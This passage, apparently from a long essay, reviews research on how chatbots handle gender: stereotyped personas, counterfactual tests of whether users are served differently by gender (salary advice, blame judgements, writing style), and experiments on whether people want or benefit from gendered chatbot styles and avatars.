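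There is therefore some evidence that models exaggerate when told to sound like a woman, but it is mixed and concerns what women think more than how they talk. Wang and colleagues give an example from GPT-4 that is closer to conversational style. As a Black woman it wrote "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey", and as a white man "Hey buddy". These phrases again suggest a stereotype, though the researchers did not count how often real people use them.

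Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied much less than people's. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually took only about three of five possible positions. The researchers blame the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, so unusual members of a group disappear. This lack of variety makes personas easier to tell apart, even if the gap between their averages is the right size. It may also lead someone who talks to many copies of a female persona such as Emma to think that women are all alike.

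Two further findings support this explanation. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with distinctive names such as "Darnell Pierre". Names often appear beside text that people wrote themselves, so they should make a model's output closer to how members of the group write. They usually did for Black women and men, though not on every model, and they helped less for white women and men. Examples of a person's writing also seem to help a model imitate them more than a description of the person does. In the Wikipedia experiment, models imitated editors better from the editors' earlier comments than from a profile, and longer profiles did not consistently help.

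A second explanation, which fits some of the same evidence, is that models may display gender in every message because they have learned to follow instructions, whatever they have learned about women. A designer who puts "woman" in a prompt presumably wants it to make a difference. Zheng and colleagues had seen something similar years earlier, when a generator given only a gender label seemed to express gender even in replies that didn't call for it. This explanation would account for why gender was easy to hear when the prompt demanded it throughout, but made little difference when it was one line in a Wikipedia editor's profile. Researchers could test the two explanations by keeping the same label and varying only how much the prompt emphasises it.

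### Making a persona less of a caricature

Names and examples are the remedies with the most direct support, but both have limits. A name also suggests race, class and age, and the model may have stereotypes about those. For examples, a designer needs messages from real people who agreed to their use. A companion app character like Emma will then sound like those people rather than like women in general, which may be an improvement.

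Wang and colleagues tried to get more varied answers from GPT-4 by raising its temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. At 1.4 the model was producing nonsense, and by most measures its answers were still less varied than people's. Describing people by something other than gender or race worked better. Three of the four models gave their widest range of answers when given short invented biographies, with details such as a cat called George and a favourite meal.

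These tests used models from 2023. Wang and colleagues expected the problem to last as long as models learned from web text that seldom identifies its authors. They left open whether other kinds of training would remove it. The chat experiment shows that some 2026 models still say "sweetie" when told to be feminine, but it doesn't show whether they say it more often than the 2023 models would have.

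Designers can test their own personas for exaggeration. Suppose Emma helps people prepare for interviews. Her designer could collect replies from women and men who do that work, count the pet names, exclamation marks and hedges in each group's replies, and compare the difference with the one between Emma and a male version of her. If no human replies are available, the designer can run the same prompt without the word "woman". That will show how much of Emma's style comes from the label, though not whether she exaggerates, and the designer can then decide whether to keep the label.

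## Are users served differently according to gender?

Even a chatbot with no gendered persona may treat women and men differently. Researchers check for this with a counterfactual test. They send the chatbot two inputs that differ only in a gender cue and compare the replies. One conversation might begin with "Hi, I'm Ashley" and the other with "Hi, I'm Brian", each followed by the same request for a fairytale. A chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, so researchers need many pairs to separate the effect of the name from chance.

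### What counts as equal treatment

The test can reveal a difference, but someone has to decide whether the difference is unfair. One standard requires the same reply for both users, apart from random variation. Another allows the replies to differ as long as they are equally good. A third requires the reply that each user would prefer.

These standards can conflict over a single request. Suppose Maria and Daniel do the same job for the same manager, and each tells a chatbot, "Write an email asking my manager for a raise." The manager likes blunt emails from men and friendly ones from women, so whether each of them gets the raise depends on both the email's tone and the sender's gender.

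| Draft | Daniel's raise | Maria's raise |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Friendly but firm | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Hesitant | $0 | $1,000 |

Daniel prefers the blunt email and Maria the hesitant one. If the chatbot writes the same email for both, one of them will get $1,000 less than the other. It can get them $3,000 each by writing a blunt email for Daniel and a friendly one for Maria, but then it treats them differently because of their gender and goes along with the manager's prejudice. If it writes the email each prefers, Maria's raise will be $2,000 smaller than Daniel's.

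An early formal definition of fairness in dialogue systems requires replies of equal quality. Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2020), in *Does Gender Matter?*, call a system *D* fair to groups A and B on a measure *M* if

E[*M*(*D*(*C*ᴀ))] = E[*M*(*D*(*C*ʙ))].

*C*ᴀ and *C*ʙ are messages that differ only in words linked to the two groups, and E is the average over many such messages. *M* turns a reply into a number, such as 1 for an offensive reply and 0 otherwise. A system can therefore be fair under one choice of *M* and unfair under another. The averages can also be equal when the treatment isn't, for instance if a chatbot gives women worse answers about cars and gives men worse answers about childcare by the same amount.

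Liu and colleagues made 300,000 pairs of Twitter messages by swapping gendered words such as "he" and "she", and gave them to two chatbots trained on Twitter conversations. One chatbot replied offensively to 36.8% of the messages with male words and 40.1% of those with female words. For the other, the figures were 21.1% and 23.8%. When a message praised a man's cute laugh and smile, one chatbot called him "the sweetest", but when the message was about a woman, it called her "kinda evil".

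Liu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of how the chatbots talked about women than of how they treated women who used them. The researchers conclude that the chatbots were less friendly to women, but the swapped words often refer to the person the message is about, not the user. For example, a man could have sent either message about the cute laugh.

### When the chatbot knows the user's name

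Later researchers changed the user's gender instead. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the user's name, which ChatGPT can store, affected its replies. They worked at OpenAI and had access to millions of real conversations, and they replayed the first message of each under names typical of women and of men. They could not replay whole conversations because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else. A language model compared the replies, and people checked a sample of its judgements.

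Eloundou and colleagues found no significant gender difference in the accuracy or clarity of the replies. They also looked for pairs of replies that reinforced a harmful stereotype. For example, one user had asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting education projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man would fit a stereotype. Because chance can produce both such pairs and their opposites, the researchers subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed a stereotype from the rate of pairs that fitted one. If 30 pairs in 10,000 fitted the stereotype and 22 reversed it, the net rate would be 0.08%.

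Across ordinary English requests, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model tested. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as "write a story", where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 but stayed below 1% for the newer models. The result in a single case can also depend on small changes in wording. In the ECE example, the difference between the two names disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request.

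These are old models, but OpenAI still runs a version of the test. The 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests, describes more than 600 requests that OpenAI chose because they had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times harder than ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias that users would encounter. That estimate could be too low if a newer model shows bias on different requests than GPT-4o-mini did.

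Low rates of stereotyping don't show that women and men get equally useful help. As Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, a test that changes only the name misses any bias from differences in how women and men write or what they write about. A general stereotype check may also miss a difference that is obvious when measured in money.

### Advice about pay

Born and colleagues sent 80,000 requests for negotiation advice to four models. The job candidates in these requests differed only in their first names and pronouns. Every model recommended a higher salary target for men. The average gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. In a separate set of 6,000 open-ended requests, in which candidates stated their gender, the gap averaged $2,408.

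The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate, such as salary, flexible hours and relocation costs. When the candidate was a woman rather than a man, the odds of a higher ranking were about 2.3 times as high for both remote work and parental leave, and about 0.6 times as high for stock options. In the open-ended advice, 80% of the suggestions about childcare support went to women, although the requests included nothing about children. Men received 89% of the suggestions about working with clients.

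To check whether these priorities followed a stereotype, Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The models gave women higher priority on the terms associated with caregivers and men higher priority on those associated with breadwinners, with a correlation of 0.71.

Someone who favours giving users what they prefer could defend the different priorities, since more women than men may want remote work. A lower salary target is much harder to defend that way. A model may be predicting what employers pay women, or how they react when women ask for more, but a candidate who follows its advice could help maintain the pay gap.

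Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow the advice. They used only names typical of white Americans and wrote all the requests in English. They also warn against quoting a single average gap, because it depends so much on the model. But the gap had the same direction in all four models, and a user is unlikely to notice it, because Maria sees only her own figure, which may look sensible until she compares it with Daniel's.

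### Who gets the blame

Which gender fares better depends on the test. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), language models advised women to ask for substantially lower salaries than men. But when models in the same study marked answers to questions, they were more likely to accept women's answers as correct wherever there was a significant gender difference.

Men also tend to fare worse when users ask a chatbot to judge their own bad behaviour. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the gender of an obvious wrongdoer in 1,298 scenarios. In one, a user who keeps bees with a partner has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else and asks whether that was reasonable. One version begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend, and the other begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend.

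In conflicts between partners, ten models placed full blame on men about 23 percentage points more often than on women. GPT-5.4 did so for 90% of men and 68% of women. Women also got more sympathy and more explanations of why they might have acted that way. In disputes at work and in public, the gap in full blame was about six points. Another language model scored the replies, but three human annotators mostly agreed with its scores on a sample of 200 pairs.

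The larger gap is hard to interpret. As Popular AI points out in *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (2026), changing the man with a girlfriend to a woman with a boyfriend changes two people's genders at once. The models might be harsher on men who behave badly, or more protective of women whose partners behave badly. In the public disputes, the other person had no stated gender, so the six-point gap there is better evidence that the user's own gender matters.

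In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations. They had GPT-4o rewrite 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, with a version of each dispute for all four combinations of genders. In one dispute, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts that the degree is worth the rent and debt. All four models tested sided with him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

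Changing one person's gender altered between 5% and 19% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because the models didn't always repeat their own verdicts on the same text. But random changes should favour women and men equally often, and 64% to 73% of all the changes favoured women. Changes favouring women outnumbered those favouring men by between 1.7% and 5.2% of comparisons.

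The other person's gender mattered more than the user's. For GPT-5 mini, the odds of blaming the user were 9.2 times as high if the other person was a woman, and about 1.5 times as high if the user was a man. (Odds are the chance of blame divided by the chance of no blame, so multiplying them by 9.2 turns a 10% chance into about 50%.) The net shift is much smaller than a reader might expect from these figures, because most disputes got the same verdict whatever the genders.

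Much of the gap that Si and colleagues found between partners therefore probably comes from protectiveness towards women. A man with a girlfriend still gets the harsher reply, whatever the reason. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. Popular AI cites another 2026 study in which men were assigned, on average, only 0.16 points more fault than women on a scale from 0 to 7.

Judging fault is one task where the strictest standard seems right. A user may prefer to hear that they did nothing wrong, but a system should judge the same conduct the same way whatever the user's gender.

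### When the only cue is the wording

A user who never mentions a name, gender or partner may still write in a way that affects the reply. For *It's How You Ask*, Katherine Van Koevering and Anjalie Field took 427 workplace requests from WildChat. There were 200 requests for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles:

- **Features that earlier research links to women.** These were hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives such as "lovely", and "we" or "our".
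- **Features that earlier research links to men.** GPT-4 removed hedges and tag questions, replaced "we" with "I", and used plainer adjectives and more numbers.

For example, a request to improve a sailing instructor's cover letter began "I was just thinking, maybe we could work together" in the women's style. The men's version included "Make this first cover letter better."

Van Koevering and Field gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model. The women's style generally led to less formal, more readable drafts with shorter words, although not for every model and type of document. The differences were clearest in emails and job applications. There were too few resignation letters to show much.

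A second experiment added an instruction to sign off with a common female or male name. The name had no significant effect on any measure, and most of the effects of style remained. The table averages GPT-4's results over both kinds of name.

| | Women's style | Men's style |
|---|---|---|
| Emails: letters per word | 4.92 | 4.97 |
| Emails: school grade level | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Job applications: letters per word | 5.27 | 5.41 |
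| Job applications: school grade level | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Job applications: number of words | 284 | 284 |

The grade level estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs. The formula is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

One extra word per sentence would therefore produce a difference of 0.4. Van Koevering and Field also describe the responses to women's style as shorter, but in this experiment the difference in length was not significant for any document type.

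The absence of a name effect doesn't necessarily contradict the research on salaries. The name in the letters was only a sign-off, whereas the name in the salary research identified the person the model was advising. Word length and readability also can't be used to detect a stereotype about how much money someone should ask for. The result is good evidence that names didn't affect the style of these drafts, but it doesn't show that names are harmless elsewhere.

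### Is it only mirroring?

Chatbots tend to match their users' wording, so a hesitant request could lead to a plainer draft without the model making any assumption about gender. Van Koevering and Field tested this by checking how well a feature of each request predicted the same feature of GPT-4's reply. The request explained at most 34% of the variation in length, vocabulary and readability, and at most about 8% for measures of style such as formality. Some hedges and adjectives carried over into the drafts, but this explained only part of the differences.

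Van Koevering and Field conclude that mirroring can't account for their results, but their test doesn't rule it out. Drafts vary mostly by topic, so a request's style could explain very little of the total variation and still cause the whole gap between the two versions. In emails, the two kinds of request differed by 15 points on a measure of formality, while the replies differed by about three, which is consistent with weak mirroring. The politeness results are better evidence for their view. The women's style contained at least seven times as much politeness, yet the replies were about equally polite.

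They also looked inside a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. At the fifth of its 28 layers, a linear probe (the kind of classifier used in TalkTuner) could tell the two styles apart with 98.8% accuracy, but women's sign-off names from men's with only 71.7% accuracy. The model's predictions changed most when the researchers replaced early-layer activations for one version of a request with those for the other.

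Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a stand-in for gender, but these results are weak evidence for that. A probe can easily recognise a request full of "maybe" and "isn't it?", and replacing the activations in the earliest layers is almost the same as replacing the request. The best layer for detecting names was also the fifth, but the researchers think it represents style and names largely separately. When they pushed the model towards the women's style, it produced phrases such as "I'm not sure", which suggests they had found a representation of hedging. A man who hedged as much would probably get the same plain draft.

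### How much of this would reach real women?

The rewritten requests were an unusually strong test. Each one combined many features, so the experiment can't show whether "we" mattered more than the hedges. Email requests averaged 9.0 hedges in the women's style and 3.3 in the men's. Three annotators rated how realistic the requests seemed on a five-point scale, and the averages were 4.37 for real requests, 4.33 for the men's style and 3.35 for the women's style. The models may therefore have responded partly to the oddness of the women's-style requests.

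Some rewrites also changed the user's request. One student wanted help writing an email to a professor about a homework grade. In the women's-style version, the student asks the chatbot to "guide me on how to write" the email, which could reasonably lead to advice instead of a finished draft. In another case, "Let's compose an email together" produced a reply that began "I'd be happy to help you". Because the measurements cover the whole reply, a friendly opening like that would make it seem plainer and less formal even if the email itself was just as good.

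Women and men differ in tentative language by only about 0.23 standard deviations on average, much less than these rewrites do. If the number of hedges in real email requests has a standard deviation of 4, which is a guess, women would average about 0.9 more hedges than men, or 16% of the 5.7-hedge difference between the rewrites. If the effect shrinks in proportion, and women and men differ to a similar degree in the other features, emails written for women would be about 0.06 of a school grade plainer. Doubling the assumed standard deviation would raise this to only about a tenth of a grade.

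The effect would be larger for people who hedge a lot. If hedging follows a bell curve, about 8% of women and 5% of men are at least 1.5 standard deviations above the overall average, so roughly three in five of these heavy hedgers are women. Heavy hedgers of either gender could repeatedly get plainer drafts.

A plainer draft is not necessarily worse, since longer words can make a cover letter pompous and word length is a poor measure of whether the letter will get someone an interview. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of drafts and decide which author seemed more competent. It called 67 pairs a tie, chose the draft from the men's style 25 times and chose the one from the women's style 11 times. This is some reason for concern, but the judge was a language model and the comparison covered only part of the data. Nobody asked employers to read the drafts, and all four models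 are now several generations old.

### Leaving gender out of the inputs

The evidence on wording is weaker than the evidence on pay and blame, but all three sets of findings are a problem for designers who hope to avoid gender by not recording it. A man asking about a quarrel with his girlfriend has to describe it, and a system that deleted every mention of her might misunderstand the quarrel.

Critics of gendered style therefore need tests of the replies as well as a rule against gender labels. Supporters of modelling gender can fairly say that models already respond to gender, but lower salary targets for women are not an example of replies that suit them better. Adapting to the individual may not be safe either, if a hesitant request leads to a less formal job application.

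### What corrections cost

Developers can reduce some of these differences by training models further after they have learned to predict text. Before this stage, GPT-4o-mini answered "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants for a user named Melissa, and about chromosomes for one named Anthony. The finished model gave both users the same answer, that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Across several models and tasks, Eloundou and colleagues found that harmful stereotypes were 3 to 12 times less common after this training. Liu and colleagues also report significant reductions from two methods they tried on older chatbots.

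But the same kind of training can leave other differences in place or make them worse. In tests on small Qwen models, Si and colleagues found that versions trained to follow instructions were often more punitive towards men than the original versions. Larger models showed stronger bias on some measures, and having a model reason before it answered did not consistently help. Developers who correct only what their tests measure may therefore miss other differences, such as in how models assign blame.

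They also have to decide what equal treatment should look like. If a model fully blames 90% of men and 68% of women for the same conduct, it could treat them equally by blaming more women, fewer men, or both. A counterfactual test can't show which rate is right.

For differences caused by wording, Van Koevering and Field consider several corrections:

- **Users could have a model rewrite their requests in a more direct style.** This adds a step and uses more of the text that users pay for, so people who hedge would pay extra for the same quality of draft.
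- **Developers could change the model's internal representation of style.** When the researchers tried this, moderate changes produced uncertain phrases or broken formatting, and larger ones produced strings of repeated words.
- **The system could standardise requests or drafts automatically.** This might remove a warmth or informality that the user wanted.
- **Developers could train models to write for the reader of a document.** Van Koevering and Field prefer this, and think it is possible because the models already set the politeness of a draft without copying the request.

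Gender would still affect how the chatbot writes Maria's email to her manager if the chatbot tried to predict how the manager reacts to women. It could show her both the blunt email and the friendly one, but she would have to choose between them based on a prediction about her manager's prejudice that may be wrong.

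## Do people want, or gain from, a style that follows gender?

An email like Maria's has to be effective with a manager, but only the user reads most of what a chatbot writes. If women and men respond best to different styles, a chatbot that fits its style to the user's gender could please more people or help more of them finish their tasks. Supporters of modelling gender expect this benefit, and researchers can test for it by giving women and men the same two styles. People may also care about the chatbot's gender, whatever their own. For example, Daniel and Maria might both prefer Emma to a male character, but that wouldn't show whether Emma should talk to them differently.

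### A friendly guide and a curt one

For *Mind the Style*, Erik Derner and colleagues asked 470 American adults to imagine that they had just arrived at a city's central station without their phone or documents and had to find an embassy on a map of the imaginary city. Of these, 312 got directions by chatting for up to eight minutes with NAVI, a GPT-4.1 chatbot, while the other 158 read instructions one step at a time. Everyone then picked one of 15 numbered buildings. Each group was about half women and half men, based on the sex on their official documents.

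NAVI had two versions, which described the same route. The researchers told the friendly one to be "warm, helpful, and polite" and to give local tips, and the direct one to be "brief, curt, and to the point". People who had chatted with NAVI then responded to 19 statements such as "The conversation flowed smoothly", which gave a satisfaction score between 19 and 133.

| | Direct NAVI | Friendly NAVI |
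|---|---|---|
| Participants | 157 | 155 |
| Found the embassy | 62% | 76% |
| Average satisfaction | 95.9 | 101.9 |

The friendly version did better on both measures, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The difference in satisfaction was *d* = 0.36. But people did not rate the friendly version as significantly more natural or helpful, and the group with written instructions found the embassy most often.

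The people who read the written instructions may have done best because they had more information, so that last result doesn't show that chatting is a bad way to get directions. The written instructions included details that both chatbots gave only when asked, for example that the right church is the tallest one and the right castle has four towers, not two.

The two chatbots differed in more than tone. The researchers told the friendly version to repeat the directions patiently if someone got confused. They gave the direct version no such instruction and told it not to suggest any follow-up or clarification. Some of the 14-point gain in success may therefore come from the extra help rather than the warmth.

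### Why the gender result is inconclusive

The friendly style raised women's satisfaction by 6.8 points and men's by 3.9. Only the women's increase was statistically significant, but chance alone would produce a difference of at least 2.9 points between the two increases about 43% of the time. The results therefore don't show that friendliness works only on women. The friendly version also nearly tripled women's odds of finding the embassy and raised men's by about a third, but this difference wasn't significant either (*p* = 0.14).

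Statisticians call a difference between two effects an interaction, and interactions are much harder to detect than the effects themselves. Suppose *N* people split evenly between two styles, and their scores have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is

2σ/√*N*

for the effect of style. To see whether that effect depends on gender, researchers have to estimate it once from the women and once from the men, then subtract. Each estimate uses only half the people, and the subtraction combines the errors of both. The standard error doubles to

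4σ/√*N*.

With 312 people and a standard deviation of about 16.5, the formulas give 1.87 and 3.75 points. Derner and colleagues report 1.87 and 3.65. Their second figure is slightly lower because their analysis also adjusted for how often people used chatbots and whether they found the embassy.

Because standard errors shrink only with the square root of *N*, a study needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the main effect, and 16 times as many to detect one that is half as large. This experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if friendliness raised women's satisfaction by about ten points more than men's, well above the average effect of six points. Detecting a true difference of 2.9 points as reliably would have taken about 4,000 people. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about four points more benefit for men to ten points more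 for women. Both the lack of a detected interaction and the pattern in the averages are therefore weak evidence about whether women and men respond differently.

### What a gender rule would need

Even a clear interaction between gender and style would not by itself justify a gender rule. If women like the friendly style a lot and men like it a little, the designer should make the chatbot friendly to everyone. Giving men the direct version helps only if they do better with it, and men in this experiment were 3.9 points more satisfied with the friendly one. The 95% interval for men runs from about −1 to 9, so a slight male preference for the direct version is possible, but a strong one is unlikely on this task.

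The table illustrates the same point with invented preferences. It gives the share of users who would get their preferred style, assuming equal numbers of women and men.

| Who prefers the friendly style | Friendly for everyone | Friendly for women, direct for men |
|---|---|---|
| 65% of women, 55% of men | 60% | 55% |
| 60% of women, 45% of men | 52.5% | 57.5% |

In the first row, the gender rule does worse than ignoring gender. In the second row, it does better but still gives more than 40% of users the wrong style, whereas a setting could give nearly all of them the right one.

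How often people used chatbots also predicted their satisfaction better than gender did. Each step up a seven-point scale of use went with 2.6 more points of satisfaction, so the heaviest users would score about 15 points higher than people who never used chatbots. With the direct version, men scored about three points lower than women, a difference that could be due to chance. Derner and colleagues conclude that their findings don't justify automatically giving women a friendly style and men a direct one.

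All the participants spoke English as their first language, and the researchers excluded people who reported being neurodivergent. Someone stranded in a strange city probably wants more reassurance than someone fixing a spreadsheet, and the difference between women and men may also vary with the situation. Derner and colleagues cite earlier research in which women responded more than men to polite or friendly systems, so whether friendliness helps women more is still worth testing in a bigger study.

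In another experiment, women and men responded differently to a chatbot's appearance. *Pitfalls of Embodiment in Human-Agent Experiment Design* (Hale, Schweitzer and Gratch, 2024) compared negotiations against an apparently male opponent with those against an agent that had no body. Women did worse against the male opponent and men did better, judging by how much they valued the outcome. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of looking male from the effect of having a body, and Hale and colleagues say that other explanations remain possible. Still, the result is a reason to check how a gendered character affects women and men separately, even if the character talks to everyone in the same way.

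### Johan and Johanna

In October 2026, news sites reported a University of Limerick experiment in which 189 people did office tasks in virtual reality with several kinds of AI assistant, including an ordinary chatbot, a faceless desktop robot and a human-like avatar that sat beside them (Landymore, 2026, *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*). The same language model ran all the assistants. The avatar was a man called Johan for 93 participants and a woman called Johanna for the other 96 (Loupia, 2026, *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d'argent en moins*). Participants had four Swiss francs to share with their assistant, and on average they paid Johanna 42 centimes less than Johan.

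*Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) puts the gap at 10.25% of Johan's pay. But the gap was 42 centimes, which is 10.25% of about 4.10 francs, and participants had only four francs to give. The percentage is probably a share of those four francs, so the relative gap would be wider than the headlines suggest. For example, if Johan received two francs on average, Johanna received about a fifth less.

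Both women and men paid Johanna less than Johan and found her less human-like, but they did not trust her significantly less or give her significantly less credit for the work. They said they had no preference between female and male attributes in an AI.

Johanna may have earned less because people value a woman's work less, even when she is a software avatar, or because she was rated as less human-like. Both avatars earned more than the robot, so people seem to pay more for an assistant that seems human. Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* notes that people generally perceive female bots as more human-like than male ones, so Johanna's low rating may have come from something particular to her, such as her face or the way she moved. With only one avatar of each gender, the experiment can't separate the effect of being female from the effect of Johanna's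 particular avatar. An experiment with ten avatars of each gender could separate these effects.

### Exploited or distrusted

Labelling a partner "female" or "male" avoids the problem of unequal avatars, because the partner can otherwise stay the same. Bazazi et al. (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as AI or human, and as male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. In this game, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. People may therefore defect out of exploitation, because they expect the other player to cooperate and want to take advantage of it, or out of distrust, because they expect the other player to defect and want to protect themselves.

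According to LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), participants exploited AI partners labelled female and distrusted those labelled male, much as they did with human partners. They exploited the female-labelled AI even more than they exploited women. On this evidence, giving a chatbot either gender can have drawbacks.

The text-based manager in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, by contrast, got similar ratings whatever its gender, even for how willing people were to work with it. One possible reason is that a rating has no consequences for the person giving it, while a choice in a game does. The Limerick experiment fits this idea, since people rated Johan and Johanna about equally trustworthy and then paid them differently. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to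 AI Managers* also found bias in ratings that people gave after winning or missing an award. A company that tests a gendered assistant only with a satisfaction survey could easily miss a difference in how people treat it.

Gendered assistants may do better in some settings. The same paper on managers cites research in which people saw female AI as warmer, which made it more acceptable in healthcare. The student in Lahore likewise felt more comfortable when the menstrual-health chatbot used a feminine verb. Trinity College Dublin reports that people typically perceive ChatGPT as male even without a gender label, but can perceive it as female when someone emphasises its ability to give emotional support.

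### What people write when they can choose

Researchers chose each participant's chatbot in these experiments, but on Character.AI users create characters for themselves and others to chat with. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) collected 2.1 million English-language greetings from characters made by about a million users. A greeting is the first message in a chat. It sets the scene for the language model and the user, and often gives the user a role. For example, a story about an arranged marriage, a recurring theme on the site, might open with a duke who doesn't look up when his new wife, played by the user, walks in.

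The greetings often made the user less powerful and more feminine than the other characters in the scene. Lee and Joseph think this could subtly reinforce gender roles. The user plays the woman, and the chatbot often plays someone with power over her, whereas UNESCO described a female assistant that obeys the user.

This is good evidence of what people write on the site, but less clear evidence of what they prefer. A woman who writes a romance for herself will naturally make the user a woman, so some of the femininity may reflect who the writers are. That wouldn't explain the lack of power, but readers enjoy many situations in fiction that they would hate in life, and someone who writes a story about a toxic relationship isn't asking for an assistant that bullies them. Other greetings let people explore gender expression, so the freedom to choose did not lead only to conventional roles.

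Lee and Joseph began with creators on the home page, moved on to the accounts those creators followed, and took at most five characters from each creator. This probably favoured well-connected creators. More than half of the site's users were 24 or younger. The greetings also reflect the choices of the person who wrote the character, and someone else may open the chat. For example, the duke's greeting casts the user as a wife, even if the user is a man who clicked on the character out of curiosity.

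### Does a preference settle the matter?

Suppose a companion app tests two versions of Emma, and most women and men prefer the one who says "aww" and calls them "sweetie". Supporters of modelling gender can argue that the app should offer her. Adults choose their own novels and friends, and a designer who withholds a character they enjoy is replacing their taste with the designer's. This is a convincing reason to let people choose the sweet Emma, but not to make her the default. The preference would also undercut the argument from realism, because users would be asking for a stereotype rather than for the way women talk.

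Critics would ask where the preference came from and who else it harms. People who have heard deferential female voices all their lives may like them because they are familiar. A restaurant's customers might prefer waitresses who flatter them, but most people would not think this entitled the owner to require flattery from the staff. The comparison is imperfect, since Emma has no dignity to lose at work and no waiter loses a job to her. The critics therefore need to show that she changes how her users treat women, and the evidence for that is thin. In the map experiment, people who talked to the friendly NAVI did not write in a friendlier style, although they did match some features of its language, such as numbers and the past tense. But those chats lasted only a few minutes, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a companion someone talks to for months.

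The critics have better evidence that people don't always endorse the preferences they act on. The participants who paid Johanna less also said they didn't care whether an AI had female or male attributes. A system trained on their behaviour would learn to favour Johan, whereas one trained on their stated views would learn to treat the two alike. It's hard to see why the behaviour should count for more when the participants themselves would probably reject it.

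People who favour adapting to the individual think a preference justifies a style only for the person who has it. If seven men in ten liked the sweet Emma, Daniel might still be one of the other three, so the app should let him pick her and drop her when he gets tired of her. This approach avoids guessing and still lets users choose a stereotype if they want one. It protects teenagers less than adults, and Character.AI has banned minors from open-ended chat since November 2025.

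It also leaves open whether people gain from what they like. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied with NAVI than other people, but less likely to find the embassy. A chatbot that learned only from satisfaction scores would get no signal of this problem. When users have a checkable goal, a designer can let them choose the tone and still measure whether they reach the goal. For example, a lost traveller who likes the warm guide could also get the full written route.
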